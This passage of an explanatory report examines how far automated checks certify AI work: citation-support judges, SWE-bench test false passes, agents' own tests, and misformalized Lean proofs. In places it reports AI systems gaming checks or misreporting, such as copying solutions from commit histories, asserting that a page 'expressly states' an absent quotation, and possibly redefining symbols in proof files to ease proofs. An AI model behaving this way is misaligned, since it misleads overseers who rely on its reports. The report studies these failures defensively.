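| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
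| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

The two easier scores, for working links and topic, are poor guides to the score for factual support. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 and the second-best topic score, but ranked tenth on factual support. The figures for Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B are less reliable because these models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries.

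The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, an agent could make. With GPT-5.4, factual support was 78.6% at 2 calls, 45.9% at 10, 37.2% at 100 and 16.7% at 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Link and topic scores stayed above 92% throughout, so anyone monitoring only those scores would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues think the agents had too many sources to keep track of.

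Part of the decline may come from the scoring. The framework compares each sentence with each of its sources separately, so a sentence that takes one fact from each of two sources can fail against both, even though together they support it. Reports based on many searches probably contain more sentences like that. The framework also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

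The factual check fails a citation if the source contradicts the sentence or lacks the fact, or if the judge model is uncertain. GPT-5.4's 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that the rest of its sentences were false. The check may also have missed facts further down the page, if it cut sources to 5,000 characters as the topic check did. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that judging only the opening of a source inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

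### How much depends on the judge

Judge models often reject good citations. Members of the same group tested this in a follow-up, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026). They generated a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered sentence called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. That citation should pass the topic check and fail the factual one. Eight judge models caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type, but rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations with a human-reviewed label of "supported".

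An overly strict judge could therefore explain only part of the low scores in the table. The judge accepted 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so it can't have rejected more than about 23% of that model's supported ones. If it was no stricter with GPT-5.4, sources supported at most 62% of GPT-5.4's citations (0.477/0.768). This limit assumes the judge never accepted a bad citation, and it would be lower if the judge did.

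Goo and colleagues ran five automatic verifiers on the same answers, written by four open-weight models. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the verifier. Three of the verifiers, compared more closely, mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. On a separate set with human labels, the most lenient of the five accepted 90% of supported citations and caught 54% of unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of unsupported citations but accepted only 25% of supported ones. The researchers conclude that unsupported-citation rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers name the same verifier and procedure.

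In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers in AI and language processing agreed with a judge model 75% of the time about whether a citation supported its claim. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 81%.

### Real papers attached to the wrong sentences

An AI agent answering a question about mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained at about 91%, and cited a PubMed record. The record exists, but it describes an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, but the PubMed identifier was wrong.

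Jeong (2026) tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on *OpenBioRQ*, a set of unsolved biomedical questions. The models had access to PubMed, a trial registry and other databases. About 35 of the 4,863 identifiers they cited (0.7%) were fabricated. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the script treated temporarily refused database requests as missing records.

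Jeong then had a judge model read each real source's title and abstract. GLM-5.1 marked 15.9% of the sources as not supporting the sentence citing them, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.6%. Reading only abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the rate, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%.

These figures count partial support as a pass. GLM-5.1 judged that 37.4% of the real citations supported their sentences and another 46.7% partly supported them. In a stricter review of 25 citations that had passed with partial support, 10 failed. A reader who needs a source for the exact sentence should therefore expect more than 15.9% of citations to fail.

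But the true rate could also be lower. A reader without medical expertise checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had flagged or disagreed about. The reader rejected 6, GLM-5.1 rejected 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 11. The reader's kappa was only 0.29 with GLM-5.1 and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.7, while the two judges had a kappa of 0.755 with each other in a separate comparison. Jeong suggests that the judges may reject borderline citations too readily, or that the reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic. Medical experts would have to settle which explanation is right.

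Jeong also audited a set of model-written reference answers, the kind that benchmark builders often use as an answer key. Nearly all their PubMed identifiers were real, but about 74% pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. A builder who checked only that the papers existed would have included those errors in the benchmark.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how a correct statement ends up with the wrong source. In many research agents, some models summarize web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences in the report to the step that introduced the fault. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of those were statements that its notes didn't support. In the rest, the statement matched the notes, but the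 orchestrator had dropped a citation, kept too few, or relied on a note that had none.

Combining sources seems to be the hard part. In another system, MS-Agent, 0.9% of sampled sentences in summaries of single documents had mistakes. AI-Q's search agent summarizes all the documents found for a query at once, and 62.0% of its sentences had mistakes. This fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues saw as the number of searches increased. The judge model used for these measurements matched human labels on 76% of a sample of sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

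### What a successful lookup adds

Confirming that a source exists adds little to a reader's knowledge of whether it supports the sentence. In Jeong's figures, which use GLM-5.1's verdicts, 99.3% of the identifiers were real and 84.1% of the real sources gave at least partial support. The probability that a citation gives at least partial support is therefore 83.5% (0.993 × 0.841) before any lookup and 84.1% after a successful one. Fabrications made up only about 4% of the bad citations, so the lookup has a false-pass rate of about 96%.

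Lookups are much more useful when models invent sources often. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, to list references in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references (50.3%) were invalid, with rates ranging from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B. The models didn't attach the references to particular sentences, so the study says nothing about support. Suppose that the real references would have supported their sentences 84.1% of the time, as in Jeong's study. A successful lookup would then raise the probability of support as follows:

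| Source of the citation | Before the lookup | After the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong's three agents | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 72% | 84.1% |
| Average over the 13 models | 42% | 84.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 4% | 84.1% |

The tasks in the two studies were very different. Jeong's agents could search databases while answering a question, whereas Xu and colleagues asked for references in bulk.

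The check has to actually look up the reference, though, rather than ask a model whether it is valid. Xu and colleagues also asked the 13 models whether each of 100 references was valid, and half were. Even with web search on, the models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The right case and the wrong page

American lawyers and judges often cite the exact page of an earlier decision that supports their statement, so researchers can vary how closely a wrong source resembles the right one. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026), Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and altered them in three ways. Verma then used fourteen model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify each citation as right or wrong based on the paragraph and the cited text.

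| Alteration | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Swap in another case cited earlier in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Keep the case but change the page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

A model that catches many wrong pages can still be less useful if it also flags many unaltered citations. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, at 61%, but it also flagged 35% of the unaltered citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of wrong pages and flagged only 4% of unaltered citations. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised the share of wrong pages it caught from 49% to 60% and slightly reduced its false alarms, to 13%.

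Some of the misses may not be real, because a neighboring page can also support the same statement. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample without seeing Verma's labels agreed with them 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma also assumed that the original citations were correct. If judges and lawyers misquote their sources roughly as often as medical researchers do, some of the false alarms were real errors.

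### Topical overlap mistaken for support

One court opinion cited page 364 of an earlier decision for a quotation that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number to 371, where the decision describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, claimed that the page explicitly made the point about context, and supplied a quotation that isn't on that page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something absent from it.

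The models did worse as the wrong source became more similar to the right one. Verma's explanation is that they treat topical overlap as support. A page from the same case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same statute, so a model that matches topics is more likely to accept it than a page from an unrelated case. A judge model asked whether a source supports a sentence may therefore be checking only whether the two share a topic, in which case a pass establishes less than the user thinks.

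Most of the wrong-page examples included a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of these errors without a language model, though it would need to allow for brackets and other small edits.

The judges tested by Leung and colleagues caught almost every planted error, probably because the researchers mostly altered the sentence, which often made it false. A model can use general knowledge to reject the claim that a Taylor series is "a finite sum" without reading the textbook. Verma changed the source instead of the sentence, so general knowledge didn't help. The vaccine citation was the same kind of error, a roughly correct statement that cited the wrong paper. A test that plants false statements may therefore greatly overestimate how well a judge would catch true statements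 with bad sources.

Goo and colleagues found a similar problem with easy test cases. They set a verifier's threshold to catch 90% of wrong passages, which were other passages from the same paper. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of the claim-and-passage pairs that people had labeled unsupported in another dataset, where the passages were closer to the claims. Resetting the threshold with harder examples brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the verifier then flagged more good citations.

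Newer models still confuse mentioning a topic with addressing it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested tools running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 on 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to storms in western Europe. The phrase was important to the argument in 18 articles and a passing mention in the other 84. All three tools correctly identified the 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. The tools weren't checking individual sentences, so this doesn't give a rate of unsupported citations. But an article that mentions the plume only in passing is usually a poor source for a claim about how it works.

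### Asking for page-level support

Verma tried to fix the problem with a stricter prompt, instructing the models to search the cited page for any quoted words, to check that the page itself supported the statement, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. With it, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs, but false alarms also rose by 1 to 25 points.

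Whether the trade is worthwhile depends heavily on the model. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations in a set of court opinions have the wrong page (an invented figure). At Verma's measured rates, the results would be:

| Model and prompt | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 19 | 106 |
| GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | 33 | 216 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, original prompt | 18 | 39 |
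| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 26 | 48 |

With GPT-4.1, a reviewer would have to look at 110 more good citations to find 14 more errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, they would have to look at about 9 more good citations to find 8 more errors.

Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more skeptical overall but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms on court opinions rose more than its catches. It seems too harsh for the other 13 configurations, where catches rose more than false alarms, and especially for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and flagged 1 point more of the good citations.

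Even so, a pass under the stricter prompt is weak evidence that the page is right. When GPT-4.1 accepts a citation in a court opinion, the odds that the citation gives the right page rather than a wrong one from the same case rise by a factor of 1.4 with the original prompt and 2.3 with the stricter one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the factor rises only from 1.5 to 2.0, because the model still accepts almost half of the wrong pages.

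## How often does code that passes its tests fail to solve the problem?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI systems real software bugs to fix and grades their patches, or proposed code changes, by running tests. Researchers re-examined patches that had passed and found that roughly 8% to 20% were wrong. The tests also reject some correct patches, so a benchmark score can be too high or too low.

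### What a test suite establishes

A passing test suite shows only that a program gives the expected outputs for the tested inputs.

Suppose a programmer writes a function to find the median of a list. It sorts the list and returns the element at position *n*/2, rounded down, where *n* is the length and positions count from zero. For [7, 1, 5], the sorted list is [1, 5, 7], the position is 1, and the function correctly returns 5. It is correct for every list of odd length, so it would pass any set of tests that uses only such lists. But for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, the element at position 2, when the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle values.

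An even-length test would catch this bug only if its author knew the right answer. Someone who thought the median was the upper of the two middle values would write 3 as the expected answer, and the function would pass. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behavior for a given input the *test oracle problem*. Without an automatic source of right answers (an *oracle*), a person has to decide whether the output is correct. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics that help testers make decisions but are sometimes wrong. A computer can generate a million lists in seconds, but each one needs a trustworthy expected answer to be much use as a test.

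### Code coverage and mutation testing

Programmers often use *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests, as a proxy for the quality of the tests. The median function fits on one line, so the single test on [7, 1, 5] gives it 100% coverage. A test that ran the function and ignored the result would also give it 100% coverage.

*Mutation testing* measures more directly whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants a small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a faulty copy, or *mutant*, if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. This is a version of the seeded-error method applied to code.

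*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared the coverage of test suites with their ability to detect faults. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. The researchers recommend using coverage to find under-tested code, but not as a quality target.

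*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, objects that developers rarely compare several suites for one program and instead want to know whether the one they have is any good. Across suites from many open-source projects, the simplest measure, the share of statements that run, best predicted how many mutants a suite killed. I think both results are right. Low coverage is a bad sign because tests can't catch a fault in code they never run, but high coverage shows only that the code ran.

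Mutation testing could expose the gap in the median tests. A mutant might use position (*n* − 1)/2, rounded down, instead of *n*/2. These are the same position for every odd length, so the mutant survives any number of odd-length tests. A tester who investigates will notice that the suite has no even-length list and add [1, 2, 3, 4], but they must also supply the expected answer. If they wrongly write 3, the original function passes the new test and the mutant, which returns 2, is killed, so the mutation score rises even though the bug remains. Mutation testing compares mutants with the existing program, so it can't reveal that the programmer and the tester both misunderstood the requirement.

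### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that the developers of a popular Python project have already resolved. Brand and Denain (2025) describe the grading in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. An AI system receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the system hasn't seen. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' patch. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the developers' patch, so they show whether a new patch breaks something that used to work. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both sets.

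In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate task for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The developers of the twelve projects had written most of the new tests to confirm that their own patch worked, not to distinguish correct from incorrect patches that other people might write.

### Wrong patches that pass

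*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests. The model chose the files, then the functions, then the lines where the new tests belonged. The researchers ran these tests on the AI patches and on the developers' patch. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test removed the *x* and *y* values from the same rows. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing values from *x* and *y* separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only an *x* value was missing.

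The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 AI patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed when the researchers added new ones. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection, 170 of 599 patches (28.4%) failed across 23 such tasks. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmark. Including mistakes made by the software that read the test logs, the researchers found 345 patches in the two benchmarks that had wrongly passed.

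*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead researcher, looked much harder for errors in 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote new tests for each task, then added tests for relevant lines that no test had run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them, which is mutation testing with more realistic faults. The finished tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), while the *UTBoost* tests rejected 105 (1.0%). The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

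The invented patches helped much more than the extra coverage did. GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and tests based on the invented patches raised it to 251.

The 19.8% may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5 saw the developers' patch and some of the tests it wrote enforced incidental details of that patch. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and corrected this problem in 53. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15% of the total. The paper's main example, a task from the web framework Django, is also debatable. The task is to add a new way to pass a database password to another program, and 25 patches fail if the password is a number instead of text. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some maintainers might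 accept those patches.

Smaller studies found lower rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that judged 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified incorrect, and another that put the rate at 12.75% among 251 patches by an early GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a patch may pass additional tests and still have faults they don't cover.

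### What maintainers would accept

In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the software. It paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects, to review 296 AI patches as they would review real contributions. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

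METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks but wrote an acceptable patch for only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

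This gap includes more than unsolved problems, because the maintainers also rejected patches that worked. Some patches didn't fix the issue, had bugs or broke other code, and these are false passes if the claim is that the patch solves the problem. The working patches were rejected for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which matters only if the claim is that the project would merge them.

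The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at the core task. Claude Opus 4 turned many failures into patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

METR also asked how close each patch was to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80% on this measure. When METR counted AI patches above that level as successes, the models' success rates were still only about half their test scores. Missing finishing touches therefore don't fully explain the gap, although a maintainer might give a low score to a patch that works but is badly written.

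METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study used one agent setup on part of one benchmark. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks and might have recognized some of the old human patches. The results suggest that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores, but METR considers that evidence weak. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

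Some requirements that maintainers raise can also be tested. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 repair tasks. Each had an extra requirement based on real code reviews, with separate tests for it. In one task, the program had to reject unsupported data types, and the extra requirement was that the error message name the type. Although the agents received the extra requirement for each task in writing, 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug (34%) broke it. The rate was 29.5% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and 45% when the researchers withheld the requirement. Because they designed every task so that a natural fix could break the requirement, the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

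### Valid patches that fail

A test can also require something the task didn't specify. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. The five leading systems had all failed to solve the same 85 of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to the other unsolved tasks gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised it to 10%.

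Eight months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI had chosen tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark even if all the others are sound, compared with Brand and Denain's upper estimate of 10%. Differences in judgement may explain part of the gap, since an expert in a project may find an unstated requirement obvious from its conventions.

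In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the developers' own solution. For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. For example, SymPy's developers had fixed three problems in the mathematics library with one patch. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

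Both audits started from tasks that models often failed. This is a sensible way to find unfair tests, but it provides little evidence about false passes, because tests that are too lenient mostly affect tasks that models pass. Brand and Denain acknowledged that passing patches might contain bugs the tests miss.

A model can also pass an unfair test by drawing on memorized details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, so the pass is better evidence of memorized Django history than of an ability to work out a fix. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce developers' patches or exact task details from memory. OpenAI stopped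 reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher found that 27% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and engineers in a separate review found 34%. The engineers gave overly lenient tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a partly independent audit by a user of the benchmark, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

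The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

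### Tests that AI agents write for themselves

Coding agents now usually write and run their own tests, and a user may see only that these passed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably such a pass shows that the code works. Its October 2026 results cover ten agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent built 73 software features in a total of 263 stages, and each stage had hidden tests.

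The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the false-pass share was 47%. By these figures, the agents' tests passed in about 77% of the stages where the code was right and 70% of those where it was wrong. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the code is right by only 1.1, about the same as the link test in the earlier invented example. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, the code was right in 68.6% of stages where its tests passed and 68.1% where they failed.

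Earlier mistakes caused much of the trouble. Agents rarely went back to test old stages, and after a failed stage they missed the earlier error 95% of the time. When an agent had got the previous stage right, 29% of its passes on the next one were false, compared with 75.5% when it had got the previous stage wrong.

But the agents also made mistakes on sound code. In 239 stages, an agent started without an earlier failure, tested every acceptance criterion and passed its own tests, yet failed the hidden ones. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54% of these failures. Like the tester who thought the median was 3, an agent can test the right requirement but expect the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues checked 60 such stages to see whether the hidden tests were unfair. In 34, the specifications explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed. In another 12, that expectation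 followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the existing code.

Tests seem more informative when the code comes from a different system than the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write tests for 619 issues and ran them on 82,579 patches collected from many coding agents. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | A pass multiplies the odds by about |
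|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 3.0 |

An agent's own tests probably reflect its misunderstandings, and it can revise its code until they pass. Both would help explain why a pass is so much weaker evidence of a correct solution in *FeatureArc*, although the tasks were different too. However, the stricter tests reject many good patches. On only 9.2% of the issues, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch, accepted every correct one and recognized the original fix. This was the best result of the 12 agents tested.

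Some of these errors may be errors in the benchmark, because Lu and colleagues used each task's official tests to label patches as correct or wrong. One issue concerned a setting that gives a web server several network addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's test accepted the addresses in any order and required an error when the setting was empty. The issue specified neither behavior, so the disagreement doesn't show which tests were right.

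Using the finished program can reveal faults that the tests missed. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that rebuilt `less`, a program for viewing text files, without access to the original. Their version passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests and went through four rounds of auditing, but it still recognized eleven command-line options that did nothing. A larger program in the same study passed all the tests its agents had written, but at first could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed the missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

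## How can a machine-checked proof prove the wrong theorem?

Lean certifies only that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. If the statement differs from what its author meant, it is a *misformalization*, and a correct proof of it proves the wrong theorem.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem, from introductory calculus, is usually stated as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) states the theorem in Lean in three ways, all of which compile.

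In the faithful version, *K* is a nonempty compact set, *f* is continuous on *K*, and the conclusion is:

∃ *x* ∈ *K*, ∀ *y* ∈ *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

In words, *K* contains a point *x* where *f* is at least as large as it is at every point *y* of *K*.

The second version leaves out "nonempty", just as the English sentence does. The empty set is compact but contains no points, so no such *x* exists and the statement is false. Lean will never accept a proof of it. Somebody might waste weeks looking for a proof, but this mistake can't cause a false pass.

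The third version swaps the two quantifiers:

∀ *y* ∈ *K*, ∃ *x* ∈ *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

Now *x* may depend on *y*, so we can choose *x* = *y*, and the inequality becomes *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*y*), which is always true. The statement therefore holds for every function on every set, even for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where *f* has no maximum. Lean is right to accept the proof, but the proof does not establish the extreme value theorem.

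### What to check in a Lean proof

The easiest check is whether the file compiles. This shows very little on its own, because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of any proof and gives only a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one `sorry` in a minor lemma also lets Lean accept everything that depends on that lemma. The next check is therefore whether the proof omits any step.

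The next thing to check is the list of axioms the proof uses. Most proofs need only Lean's three standard axioms, and an extra one could simply assume the result. The command `native_decide` also adds to the list because it hands part of the work to Lean's compiler, so the user has to trust much more code than the small kernel. The flaw in Lean that came to light in September 2026 was in the checking software, not in any statement.

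A proof can pass all these checks and still prove something other than the statement its author started with. An AI system that searches for a proof often edits the same file that contains the statement. It could redefine a symbol so that the statement looks the same but is easier to prove. Comparator, a tool from the nonprofit that develops Lean, guards against this. A person supplies a trusted file containing the statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go. Comparator then checks that the submitted file proves exactly that statement from the same definitions, using only the permitted axioms.

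This kind of check is fairly new. In December 2025 Jason Rute complained in the Lean community's chat that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for proofs from cranks or AI systems, where the author may not be careful or honest. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean code in August 2026, it included files for Comparator. According to noze, the ten main files contain no `sorry` and no `native_decide`, and the release declares only the three standard axioms. The only uses of `sorry` are in the Comparator files, where they are expected.

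The swapped version of the extreme value theorem would pass every check described so far. If the trusted file contains the swapped statement, Comparator will confirm that the submission proves it.

Two checks remain, and both need someone who understands the mathematics. One is whether the definitions are right. A problem in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems in Lean, gives a real number *r* whose cube root plus its reciprocal equals 3, and asks for a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. The Lean version writes the cube root as *r* to the power 1/3, but Lean's mathematics library defines powers of negative numbers in a way that suits more advanced work, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 instead of −2. A negative *r* then satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion, so the formal statement is false, as *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) proved in Lean.

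The last check is whether the whole statement matches the claim. Another miniF2F problem asks for the maximum of an expression in three whole numbers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, but the Lean version requires only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it ever reaches 112. If 112 were replaced with 1,000, the statement would still be true and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

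### Where misformalizations come from

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems, that people and AI systems can try to prove. Contributors have found and fixed 291 misformalizations. The paper sorts these into three levels by whether the translation into Lean was wrong, the informal statement left something out, or the informal statement was not what its author intended.

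| Level | Type of error | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | A parenthesis in the wrong place |
| Translation | Lean's types or operations behave unexpectedly | 103 | A definition goes wrong at 0, which Lean counts as a natural number |
| Translation | Part of the informal statement is misrepresented | 140 | The Lean version drops an assumption |
| Underspecified | Unwritten convention | 23 | The problem concerns only sufficiently large numbers |
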